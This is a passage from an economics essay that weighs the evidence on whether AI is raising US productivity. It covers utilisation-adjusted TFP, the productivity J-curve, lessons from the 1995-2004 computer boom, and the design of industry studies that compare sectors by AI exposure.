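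The correction assumes that hours per worker still move with effort as they did in the past. Employers who cannot find staff because of immigration restrictions may lengthen the working week without anyone working harder, and the method will then subtract too much. If firms have hoarded labour, surplus staff may get busier on normal hours when orders recover, and the method will then miss much of the rise in effort and count it as better technology. The quarterly series also omits the original method's corrections for market power and for resources moving between industries.

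Revisions to productivity estimates are a further problem. In *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks* (2021), André Kurmann and Eric Sims compared successive vintages of the San Francisco Fed series and found large differences, mainly because the estimates of utilisation had changed. The revisions were big enough to change researchers' conclusions about how the economy responds to news of future technology.

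The latest figure will probably change too. BEA has raised its estimate of second-quarter GDP growth from 1.5% in early September to 2.2% now. If business output rose to match and the utilisation estimate stayed the same, the 0.42% decline would shrink to about 0.2%. In the August vintage, utilisation-adjusted TFP had fallen at annual rates of more than 2% in each of the two most recent quarters. It would need to have grown at a rate of more than 3% in the third quarter of 2026 to show any growth over the year to that quarter.

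### Two accounts of TFP that seem to conflict

Luck argues against an AI boom partly because utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago notes in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group that TFP shows the same pickup as labour productivity.

These accounts use different measures over different periods. Syverson's remark fits TFP before the utilisation adjustment, averaged over several years. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a San Francisco Fed analysis, reports utilisation-adjusted TFP over a similar period.

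| Average annual growth | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity (BLS) | 1.5% (2007–19) | 2.2% (2019–25) |
| TFP (BLS) | 0.6% (2007–19) | 1.0% (2019–25) |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP (Li) | 0.5% (2005–22) | 0.7% (2023 to mid-2026) |

TFP has therefore picked up along with labour productivity, but much of the gain disappears once TFP is adjusted for utilisation. Luck's figure covers a single weak year. It comes from the 4 June vintage, as the St. Louis Fed notes, and the August vintage added an even weaker quarter.

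Li's average is the better guide to the whole pickup because single years of this series are very noisy. Business-sector productivity grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Adjusted TFP accounts for only about 0.2 points of that one-point rise, capital deepening and utilisation for about 0.6, and labour quality for the rest.

The measured change in TFP growth also depends on the baseline. BEA compares 2021–2024 with all of 1997–2021, which includes the computer boom, and finds that TFP growth slowed slightly, from 0.66% to 0.60%.

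The last year is harder to reconcile with the survey of time savings. If AI added 0.3 points to TFP growth while adjusted TFP stood still or fell, something else must have reduced it by a similar amount. The discrepancy could reflect idle data centres, an excessive utilisation adjustment, or workers overstating the time they saved.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson and other economists suggest another reason AI's gains might be missing from the statistics. Firms have to train staff and redesign their work before a major new technology pays off, and statisticians rarely count this effort as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

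Suppose an insurer's 100 employees each handle 1,000 claims a year. In 2025 and 2026, five of them stop handling claims to redesign the company's procedures around AI. In 2027 those five return to claims, and with the new procedures the 100 employees handle 110,000 claims in total.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 | 110,000 |
| Value of redesign work, in claims | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
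| True output | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Measured productivity growth | | −5% | 0% | 15.8% |
| True productivity growth | | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Even the 10% overstates the gain in efficiency, because the new procedures are an asset that took 10,000 claims' worth of work to create. If such an asset has to earn 20% a year to cover its cost, 2,000 of the extra claims are a return on that investment and only 8,000 are TFP. Statisticians who do not count the asset would attribute the entire measured rise to TFP.

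The J-curve lowers measured growth below true growth only while firms devote a larger share of their resources to uncounted investment each year. The insurer spent as much on redesign in 2026 as in 2025, so measured growth was accurate in 2026, even though the measured level of productivity was still too low.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that standard statistics may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 points a year, mainly because of software, and finds much smaller effects in Europe and Japan. If the hidden investment consisted only of staff time, an understatement of 1.6 points would require the average full-time employee to spend about an hour more on it each week than the year before, or more than four extra hours a week after four years. Some firms may be doing this, but it is hard to believe that the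 whole economy is doing it for AI alone. An understatement of 0.3 points a year would require only about 12 extra minutes a week each year, which is much more plausible.

Without such a limit, the J-curve can fit any result. Slow productivity growth would mean that firms are still investing, and fast growth that the investment has paid off. Syverson says the period of understated growth can last well over a decade, so waiting for the later overshoot is not a practical test.

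Better tests are available now. Surveys could ask how many hours employees spend on AI training and redesign, and whether that number is rising. Furman told Yicai that some firms are still in the downward part of the curve. If so, the firms that have already made large gains should mostly be those that began investing earlier, since they should be past the dip. Researchers have also inferred hidden investment from share prices, but this works poorly during an AI boom because high prices may reflect excessive optimism.

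In its early stage, the J-curve lowers measured productivity growth, so it cannot explain why measured growth has risen since 2022. It instead supports the claim that true growth is even faster than officially measured.

### What the accounts leave out about causes

Growth accounting shows which inputs grew, but not why. Expensing under the 2025 tax law, for example, saves companies about 3% on servers. Suppose this led them to buy 5% more. Without the law, the stock of AI equipment in the earlier example would have grown by about 37% instead of 40%, and would have contributed 0.37 points to growth instead of 0.4. The law would therefore have caused 0.03 points of the growth, but the accounts would list the full 0.4 under AI capital.

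The effects of other policies, and of AI itself, can also appear in misleading components of growth accounting. Immigration restrictions that reduce hours worked raise capital per hour, which counts as capital deepening even if firms buy no new capital. When shareholders spend their AI gains in restaurants, waiters get busier and measured utilisation rises. A manufacturer that responds to tariffs by making the same goods with fewer hours raises its measured TFP.

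AI's effects can also appear under other headings. When better technology makes equipment more profitable, companies usually invest until capital has grown about as fast as output. In the long run, a rise of 0.3 points in annual TFP growth therefore raises labour productivity growth by about 0.5 points (0.3 ÷ 0.61), and the accounts record the extra 0.2 as capital deepening. If AI caused the rise in TFP, it also caused the extra investment, even if that investment went into equipment unrelated to AI, such as delivery vans.

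Growth accounts cannot divide the credit between AI and the tax law, because they do not estimate how many servers companies would have bought without the law, or how many without AI.

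## How growth accounting did in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004

Economists have already used growth accounting to study one technology boom, and enough time has passed to check their answers. US labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 2.5% in the late 1990s. Economists argued for more than a decade over how much of that rise came from computers, and they still disagree on parts of the question.

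### Solow's remark and Greenspan's bet

Robert Solow, who pioneered growth accounting in the 1950s, wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Commentators now apply the remark to AI, according to *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026).

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, argued in 1994 that there was no puzzle, because computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they estimated that the stock of computers grew about 17% a year in the early 1990s. But computers earned only 1.4% of business income, so they added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth (17% × 1.4%). In the late 1990s the stock grew 36% a year and earned 1.8% of income, which raised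 its contribution to about 0.6 points.

Computers have to earn a lot for their price because they lose value quickly. By Oliner and Sichel's figures for 1997, a $1,000 personal computer had to earn its owner about $680 a year. Of that, $300 covered depreciation, $340 made up for the falling price of computers, and $40 was a normal return.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had to act before anyone had such estimates. By the summer of 1996 unemployment was a little above 5%, and many economists expected inflation to rise if unemployment stayed below about 6%. Several of his colleagues wanted higher interest rates, but Greenspan thought productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed, partly because those figures implied that many service industries had been getting less efficient for years, which was hard to believe. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged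 for the rest of the year.

Unemployment later fell to 4.2% without pushing up core inflation. But low inflation did not prove Greenspan right, since lucky shocks could also have produced it, as the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon pointed out. Warsh's hope for lower rates in 2026 rests on the same reasoning as Greenspan's.

### The estimates of 2000

Oliner and Sichel found that labour productivity growth rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Firms' growing stock of information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, accounted for 0.46 points of the 1.05-point rise. More efficient production of computers and the chips inside them added another 0.26 points, so IT accounted for about two thirds of the rise in total.

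Oliner and Sichel inferred chipmakers' efficiency gains from prices. If chip prices fall much faster than the prices of what chipmakers buy, chipmakers must be getting more efficient, or they would go out of business. Weak demand after the Asian financial crisis could also have pushed chip prices down, so they checked the profits of Intel, the largest chipmaker. Its profit margin had risen from 20% to 25%, which fits better with falling costs than with weak demand.

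In *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Kevin Stiroh of the New York Fed reached a similar total with a different method. They counted the services that people get from their own homes, cars and appliances as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the economy. They traced the boom to a faster fall in computer prices, from 15% a year in the early 1990s to 28% a year in 1995–98. They found little sign that IT made its users more efficient beyond the direct effect of better equipment. Finance and other services had bought a lot of IT, but their productivity growth still lagged.

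Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, accepted that productivity growth had sped up but doubted that all of the gain would last. The table breaks down each estimate of the acceleration, in percentage points a year.

| | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and Stiroh | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 1991–95, 1996–99 | 1990–95, 1995–98 | 1972–95, 1995–99 |
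| Rise in productivity growth | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Business cycle | Not estimated | Not estimated | 0.54 |
| More capital per hour | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.26 | 0.63 (all TFP) | 0.29 |
| TFP elsewhere | 0.43 | Included above | 0.00 |
| Labour quality and price measurement | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.19 |

Gordon's cyclical effect is the main difference. When demand grows faster than trend, firms are slow to hire, and hours eventually rise by only about three quarters as much as output. If output grows one point faster than trend, output per hour gains about a quarter of a point, and more while hiring catches up. These gains disappear when growth returns to normal. The boom also relied on two trends that could not continue, falling unemployment and a current-account deficit that had grown from 1.5% to 3.9% of GDP.

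Gordon had to estimate the trend because it can't be observed directly. He chose the post-1995 output trend that best explained how hours behaved, and assumed that unemployment could not stay below 5% without raising inflation. Assuming 4.5% instead would have moved 0.11 points from the cycle to the trend.

After removing the effect of the business cycle, Gordon found no gain in TFP outside computer making. In the 88% of the private economy that did not make durable goods, trend productivity growth had risen by only 0.24 percentage points, or 0.05 after correcting for labour quality and changes in price measurement. The extra computers alone should have added more than that, so he concluded that TFP growth in this part of the economy had slowed.

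The disagreement was narrower than it looked because Gordon took his capital-deepening figures from Oliner and Sichel. They attributed 0.43 percentage points to TFP outside computer production, and Gordon attributed 0.54 points to the business cycle, so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether the same half-point came from better technology or busier workers.

Gordon's estimates rose as new data arrived. In June 1999 Gordon put the increase in trend productivity growth at only 0.3 percentage points, and computer makers could account for all of it. Their productivity grew by 35% a year and they produced 1.5% of output, so they contributed about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.2 before 1995. Gordon inferred that using computers had added nothing to the increase. That October the Bureau of Economic Analysis published a large revision that, among other changes, began to count software as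 investment. With the new data Gordon's estimate went to 0.5 points, and by the autumn of 2000 it was 0.81.

Estimates also depended on how economists treated computers. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, estimated hardware's contribution to output growth at −0.27 percentage points a year, while his colleague Karl Whelan put it at 0.82. Whelan counted old computers as fully productive until their owners scrapped them. Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work so much that the disruption outweighs the benefit until the investment boom ends, an idea close to the J-curve.

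The internet got much of the public attention but had contributed little to growth by 1999. Oliner and Sichel started from a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales that year and assumed that selling online saved 10% of costs. The savings came to $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, spread over several years.

### McKinsey and Walmart

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, spent a year studying industries one by one, with Solow chairing its advisory committee. Its report, *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), attributes nearly all of the acceleration to six industries: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecoms, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. The other 70% of the economy accounted for 62% of the increase in IT intensity, but its industries' gains and losses in productivity growth roughly cancelled out.

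Walmart was the leading example. In 1987 it had 9% of the general merchandise market and was 40% more productive than its competitors. By the mid-1990s it had 27% of the market and was 48% more productive. Competitors copied its large stores, warehouse methods and electronic links with suppliers, and raised their productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. IT helped, but much of what Walmart did was unrelated to it. Wholesalers made similar gains by automating warehouses with bar codes and scanners, mostly using technology from before 1995.

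McKinsey therefore credited competition and management more than IT. Hotels and retail banks had also invested heavily in IT, but their productivity growth slowed. Banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee in four years and did not fully use them. Some of the spending went on preparing for the year 2000, when older software might have misread dates. That work kept systems running but did not make workers more productive.

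The business cycle also contributed. McKinsey attributed about half the gain in securities trading to the soaring stock market, and almost half the gain in general merchandise retailing to shoppers buying more expensive goods as they grew richer.

The Walmart story is persuasive only for general merchandise, which produced just 16% of retailing's acceleration, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. The finding that six industries account for nearly all of the acceleration is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose six of ten equally large industries speed up by one point and the other four slow down by one point. The net gain equals that of two industries, so an analyst could say that two industries explain all of it even though six sped up.

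### The policy explanations

Many people credited policy instead. The federal budget moved from a deficit of more than 4% of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of more than 2% in 2000, and supporters of deficit reduction argued that lower government borrowing made it cheaper for firms to invest. The 1996 welfare reform pushed people on benefits to find work. The Telecommunications Act of the same year opened telephone markets to more competition, and the North American Free Trade Agreement and the new World Trade Organization lowered trade barriers.

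None of the growth accounts estimated these effects, but they provide some evidence. Cheaper borrowing should encourage all investment, not only in computers. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, non-IT capital added 0.32 percentage points more to annual output growth in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s, which is consistent with a benefit from deficit reduction. But hours also grew faster, so non-IT capital per hour worked barely increased, and it added just 0.04 points to the rise in productivity growth. If deficit reduction helped, then apart from making IT cheaper to finance, it mostly made the economy larger rather than more productive.

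Welfare reform would also have raised hours more than productivity. Many of the people it brought into work had little experience, which lowers average output per hour. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that labour quality grew more slowly as employers ran out of available workers, though a strong job market would have had that effect even without reform.

The evidence for regulation is better. McKinsey found that the government's licensing of new radio spectrum increased competition in mobile telephony, which cut prices and let companies spread their staff costs over more customers. New rules on securities trading reduced costs and raised volumes. These were narrow changes in two industries, and the spectrum licences were separate from the better-known Telecommunications Act of 1996.

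In Virginia Postrel's *Lessons in Keeping Business Humming, Courtesy of Wal-Mart U*, Lenny Mendonca of McKinsey also pointed to European rules on land use, shop hours and what stores may sell. Light regulation may explain why Walmart developed in America, but America already had light regulation before 1995, so that alone cannot explain why growth sped up then. None of these studies shows a clear effect from trade opening.

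### How the claims held up

The 2001 recession was the first real test of whether about half a point of the gain in productivity growth had been cyclical. If it had, productivity growth should have slowed once the boom ended. Instead, output per hour rose by about 2% during 2001, far more than usual in a recession, and by more than 2.8% a year from 2000 to 2006. The acceleration had not depended on an overheated economy.

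The years after 2000 also challenged the view that IT drove the acceleration. Firms cut their IT investment sharply, so many analysts expected productivity growth to fall. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that IT's contribution did fall, while TFP growth outside IT production rose by about three quarters of a percentage point. Some of this rise came from cost cutting, as Gordon had suggested. The industries whose profits dropped most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to make the largest productivity gains in the next few years.

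Industry comparisons settled another part of the dispute. In June 2001, Stiroh's *Investing in Information Technology* showed that productivity growth had risen in 38 of 61 industries. The full study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2002. Stiroh sorted the industries by IT's share of their capital in 1995, before most of the acceleration, because industries that were already doing well might have bought more computers afterwards. Weighted by employment, productivity growth rose by 3.7 percentage points in the two industries that made IT, 1.4 points in the 26 that used it heavily and 0.1 points in the other 29.

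Stiroh's finding was strong evidence that computers had helped the firms that used them. A boom in demand could have produced the same pattern only if it favoured IT-heavy industries. However, Stiroh did not adjust for the business cycle, and noted that IT spending may also reflect accompanying changes such as reorganisation and new skills.

In 2007 Oliner and colleagues repeated the accounting with revised data, correcting for firms using workers and machines harder and for the disruption of installing equipment. The two corrections roughly cancelled out. Gordon had been right about the harder use, but the investment boom had also taken staff away from producing goods for sale.

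The revisions also lowered productivity growth for 1995–2000, from the 2.8% a year that Stiroh reported in mid-2001 to about 2.5% by 2007. With less growth to explain, using and making IT more than accounted for the whole rise, leaving no net gain from everything else. For TFP outside IT making in the late 1990s, Gordon's figure of zero looks closer than Oliner and Sichel's original 0.43.

Forecasters did not predict the end of the boom well. McKinsey Quarterly's *What's right with the US economy* predicted that productivity would grow 1.6% to 2.5% a year over the following years, and growth at first ran above that range. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues expected about 2.25%, with a range of 1.25% to 3.25%, while Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected about 2.5% for the next decade. Productivity grew 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

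In 2014 John Fernald dated the productivity slowdown to around 2004, before the 2008 recession, and found it mainly in industries that made IT or used it intensively. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly reports that labour productivity growth slowed every year from 2002 to 2006. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) attributes more than 80% of the slowdown to manufacturing, wholesale and retail. McKinsey's main examples from the boom therefore also contributed to the slowdown, as one would expect if reorganising shops and warehouses gave a large one-time gain.

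Also in 2014, *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and co-authors, challenged the wider belief that IT was still transforming the industries that used it. The paper studied manufacturing outside computer making and found little evidence that productivity grew faster in IT-intensive industries after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output fell and employment fell even more. This agrees with Oliner and colleagues, who found no link between IT and changes in industry productivity growth after 2000. It does not overturn Stiroh's result, because the study left out retail, wholesale and finance.

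Counting from late 1995, these questions took between six and nineteen years to settle, and some are still open.

| Claim | Verdict | Years to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth had really risen | Held | About 6 |
| Computers did nothing for the industries using them | Failed | About 6 |
| IT caused most of the rise in 1995–2000 | Held, within growth accounting | About 12 |
| Much of the rise was cyclical | Mostly failed | About 12 |
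| Faster growth would last | Failed after about 2004 | About 19 |
| Competition and management mattered more than IT | Plausible in some industries | Not settled |
| Policy caused part of the rise | Never measured for the whole economy | Not settled |

Economists never agreed on why TFP growth outside IT production sped up in the decade after 1995. The Chicago Fed noted in 2003 that there was little information about the source of the acceleration, although case studies suggested that IT could help indirectly, for example when on-board computers let trucking firms keep their trucks fuller. Wang and Pearson of the Boston Fed found that TFP growth sped up and then slowed in most industries, which makes a single cause confined to a few of them unlikely.

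### How 2026 differs

The current pickup began in late 2022, so it has lasted about as long as the 1990s acceleration had when Oliner and Sichel published their estimates of IT's contribution. Those estimates were roughly right, but the economy of the late 1990s looked quite different from today's.

Oliner and Sichel's figures imply that hours worked in nonfarm business grew about 2.2% a year in 1996–99, up from 1.2% in the early 1990s, while output growth rose from 2.8% to 4.9%. Hours also rose in the quiet early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995. In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, hours grew at a rate of only 0.1%. Luck, writing for CSIS, argues that today's pattern looks more like 2009, when firms cut hours faster than output.

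Firms were hiring so fast in the late 1990s that they cannot have raised productivity mainly by shedding surplus staff, so the main alternative explanation to technology was harder work. In 2026 the end of labour hoarding is also a serious alternative, though an analyst cannot distinguish it from AI using flat hours alone.

The years after 2000 may be a closer match to 2026. Hours barely grew then either, measured productivity rose quickly, and much of the gain appeared in TFP outside the technology industries. The productivity growth faded within a few years. The match is imperfect because firms then were cutting costs after profits fell, whereas in 2026 labour's share of output is at a record low, which leaves a larger share for owners.

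In the 1990s, efficiency gains in making computers and their chips added about a quarter of a percentage point to the rise in American productivity growth. Much of the equivalent gain in the AI buildout counts towards the productivity of other countries, because they make much of the hardware.

Quality-adjusted computer prices fell 28% a year in the late 1990s, which led firms to buy more computers. In 2026, by contrast, memory chips are getting more expensive as data-centre builders compete for them. Part of what companies spend on AI hardware is therefore going on higher prices rather than more computing power, and counting it all as new capital would overstate AI's contribution to productivity.

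## Comparing industries and firms by their exposure to AI

Stiroh's comparison of 61 industries gave better evidence that computers had helped the firms using them than any growth account did. Economists now make similar comparisons for AI. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up more at law firms and software companies than at builders and restaurants, where AI can do less of the work. Comparing industries removes much of the influence of the business cycle, which affects nearly all of them, but it also removes any effect that AI has on all industries alike.

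### The regression

An exposure design estimates an equation like this:

Δgᵢ = α + βEᵢ + γXᵢ + eᵢ

Δgᵢ is the change in industry *i*'s annual productivity growth from an earlier period to a later one, and Eᵢ is the industry's exposure to AI. Xᵢ is a set of controls, other characteristics such as how much of the work people can do from home, and eᵢ covers everything else. The slope β is the extra acceleration associated with one more unit of exposure. Ignoring the controls, the intercept α is the acceleration of an industry with no exposure.

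The equation uses the change in growth because exposed industries were often already growing faster. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Since 2010, it has grown by 7.7% a year in the sector and 1.2% in the economy, so the sector sped up by only about 5 points more than the economy did, less than half the 11.5-point gap in the latest year's growth. One year of data is noisy, and the sector includes data centres, so some of the gain may come from selling AI services rather than using them.

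Subtracting past growth isolates AI's effect only if exposed and unexposed industries would have sped up or slowed down equally without AI. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. They cannot test it directly, but they can run the same regression on years before generative AI existed. If exposure also predicts which industries sped up from 2010–14 to 2015–19, something other than generative AI links exposure to acceleration.

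Research on jobs shows why it matters when a gap between more and less AI-exposed groups began. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, whose study is described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations. But the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Morgan Frank and co-authors reported similar results in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) also proposes comparing firms only with others in the same industry and year, or dropping the most exposed industries.

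*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) illustrates both the method and how its results can be misread. It compares the 11 industries in the sectors that used AI most in 2022 with 50 other industries. The table gives each group's average annual growth, in percent.

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
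| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

TFP growth in the AI-intensive industries rose by a statistically significant 2.15 percentage points relative to the rest, but about two fifths of that gap comes from a slowdown in the other industries. For labour productivity, their slowdown accounts for nearly all of the 1.3-point gap. AI is unlikely to have caused the other industries to slow down in 2022 and 2023, when pandemic distortions were unwinding and interest rates were rising quickly.

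The estimate is also too large to be AI's effect. If the AI-intensive industries produce about a third of private output, 2.15 points of extra growth there would add roughly 0.7 points a year to national TFP growth, but BLS finds that TFP growth rose by only 0.4 points between 2007–19 and 2019–25. When Highfill and Samuels instead classified sectors by their 2018 AI use, finance replaced education in the AI-intensive group. The TFP gap then fell to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

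### Measuring exposure

Researchers measure exposure by what AI could do, what people use it for, or what firms report in surveys. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored occupations by how well AI can supply the abilities each one requires. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that language models and related software could complete in less than half the time. Researchers score an industry by averaging its workers' occupation scores. If half the staff are accountants with a score of 0.6 and half are cleaners with 0.1, the industry scores 0.35.

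The Felten index predates ChatGPT, so nobody could have fitted it to what happened afterwards, as *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out. But such a score doesn't measure whether anyone uses the technology, and it can go out of date. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) tested several scores on firms' job postings after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. With controls included, the older scores generally did not predict which firms changed their hiring. A newer measure of exposure to AI agents did, six and nine months later. These results concern hiring, but older scores could also miss productivity gains from agents.

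Usage data come from AI companies, which match users' conversations to occupational tasks, but these users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business conversations. They ran the same employment regression repeatedly, changing only the usage data. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and reweighting the data to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%. Estimates based on one company's logs therefore partly reflect who its customers are.

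The Census Bureau asks firms directly about their AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, though only about 10% responded to its latest set of detailed AI questions (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Adoption reached about 18% in April 2026 and was highest in information, professional services and finance. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function. Adoption on the old wording had reached about 10%, according to TechInformed, so an analyst who joined the two series would see a surge that mostly reflects the new question. The Economic Innovation Group found that the size of the jump varies by sector, so the new wording can also change the ranking of industries.

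Measured AI use also differs between surveys of firms and surveys of workers. In professional services and finance, about 30% of firms report using AI, but more than 60% of workers do, according to figures that TechInformed took from a Federal Reserve note. Employees often use tools that their employer has not adopted.

Growth can also lead to adoption. A firm with rising sales has the cash to buy software and the spare management time to introduce it. Çakır Melek and Miller found that an industry with 10 points more adoption had about 2 points faster annual productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. If AI caused that whole difference, each adopting firm of average size would have gained about 20% a year, which is not believable. The same slope would appear if AI had no effect on growth but growth raised adoption, so that industries growing by 4% a year had 30% adoption and those growing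 by 1% had 15%. Çakır Melek and Miller say that causality can run both ways.

Struggling firms may also adopt AI to cut costs, which would hide a real benefit. Researchers usually address this by measuring exposure before the growth it is supposed to explain, as Stiroh did with computers. They can also use an old score of how exposed a firm's tasks are to AI to predict adoption. Suppose 30% of highly scored firms and 10% of others adopt AI, and productivity growth sped up by one percentage point more in the highly scored firms. Dividing that one point by the 0.2 gap in adoption gives a gain of 5 percentage points for each firm that adopted because of its higher exposure. This works only if the score affects productivity solely through AI use, which would not hold if, for example, highly scored firms also gained more from remote work.

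### Luck and Syverson

Luck's test, published by CSIS, is the strongest evidence against a large AI effect on industries so far. He used six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million Claude conversations. None predicted which industries had slower growth in hours after 2022 or a speedup in productivity through 2024, the latest year with published industry detail.

He then replaced AI exposure with a measure of each industry's labour hoarding through 2021, which did predict where growth in hours slowed most. Labour hoarding remained a strong predictor when he added each AI measure to the regression in turn, but none of the AI measures predicted the slowdown.

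Labour hoarding clearly has more support than AI as an explanation for the slowdown in hours. But an industry can cut hours because its sales are falling, so the result does not prove that hoarding explains the productivity gains. Measurement error may also account for part of the link between hoarding and the slowdown. If statisticians overstated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have hoarded workers and then let them go.

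Syverson's August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group gives a slightly more favourable picture. He multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked to get its contribution to national productivity growth. He then plotted the change in that contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 against the sector's AI adoption in the 2025 Census survey. Sectors that had adopted more AI contributed more of the pickup, but the link was too weak to rule out chance.

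Retail weakened the correlation between AI adoption and productivity acceleration, because its productivity sped up a great deal while its adoption stayed low. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson describes leaving retail out as living dangerously. Dropping an inconvenient sector after seeing the results would make almost any pattern look stronger. It is sounder to drop each sector in turn and report the range of correlations. Here the range is wide enough that a single industry can determine the result.

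The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since neither found a statistically significant effect. Luck's productivity data also end a year earlier than Syverson's, and Syverson's outcome gives large sectors more weight. A 6-point acceleration in the information sector, which employs 1.8% of workers, adds 0.1 points to Syverson's measure, while a 2-point acceleration in a sector with 10% of hours adds 0.2. Syverson's adoption figures come from the end of his period, so they may partly reflect which sectors had grown.

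Another apparent conflict arises because one study measures growth and another measures the change in growth. Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas, in *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, used BLS data on 59 industries, also ending in 2024. They found a strong positive link between task exposure and labour productivity growth from 2021 to 2024. Luck looked at which industries sped up, and exposed industries such as software publishing were already growing quickly. In the 59-industry study, the link between exposure and TFP growth was positive but not significant. Exposed industries also added more computers and other information processing equipment, so some of their labour productivity gain probably came from capital deepening.

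Soto and colleagues found that productivity growth was higher in sectors more exposed to AI, but that the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure sectors were fairly consistent over time. This supports Luck's reading, because the gap in growth between the groups should have widened if AI were already adding a lot to productivity.

Data that end in 2024 can rule out only a large effect. If changes in productivity growth vary across 60 industries with a standard deviation of 3 points for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimated effect of one standard deviation of exposure has a standard error of 3/√60, or about 0.4 points. A study can then detect only effects above roughly 0.8 points a year. In late 2024, workers in information services reported in surveys that AI saved them 2.6% of their hours, compared with 1.4% for all workers. Spread over two years, that difference is 0.6 points a year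 for one of the most exposed industries, or perhaps 0.3 points for an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average. With an effect of that size, the estimate would be statistically significant only about one time in nine.

The data also end in 2024, before many of the businesses that now use AI had adopted it and before agents could do long software tasks. Workers' reported time savings grew by about half between late 2024 and early 2026. Luck's result is therefore good evidence that AI did not start the pickup, but weak evidence about AI's role in 2026.

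Newer data give more support to an AI effect. In a Dallas Fed article, *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, Davis found that productivity has grown 3.7% a year since early 2024 in the three most exposed sectors (information, finance and professional services) and 1.7% in the rest of the economy. Davis then repeated the comparison in the European Union, where people use Claude about half as much. Exposure and productivity growth were uncorrelated there, which suggests that the exposed sectors were not just growing faster everywhere. Across countries, the link between exposure and productivity growth was stronger where people used AI more.

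Davis's comparison removes industry trends common to rich countries, which comparisons within the United States cannot do, but it leaves other differences between countries. The US information sector includes the largest AI companies, and Germany, where exposed sectors did poorly, has had a weak economy for several years. Claude usage also has the selection problem that Yin and Ogut identified. The article supports an AI effect in a few American sectors since 2024, but does not reliably estimate its size.

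### Evidence from firms

Comparing firms within one industry controls for anything that affects the whole industry, such as a change in demand for software. But the best recent firm data come from surveys in which managers judge the effect of AI themselves. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

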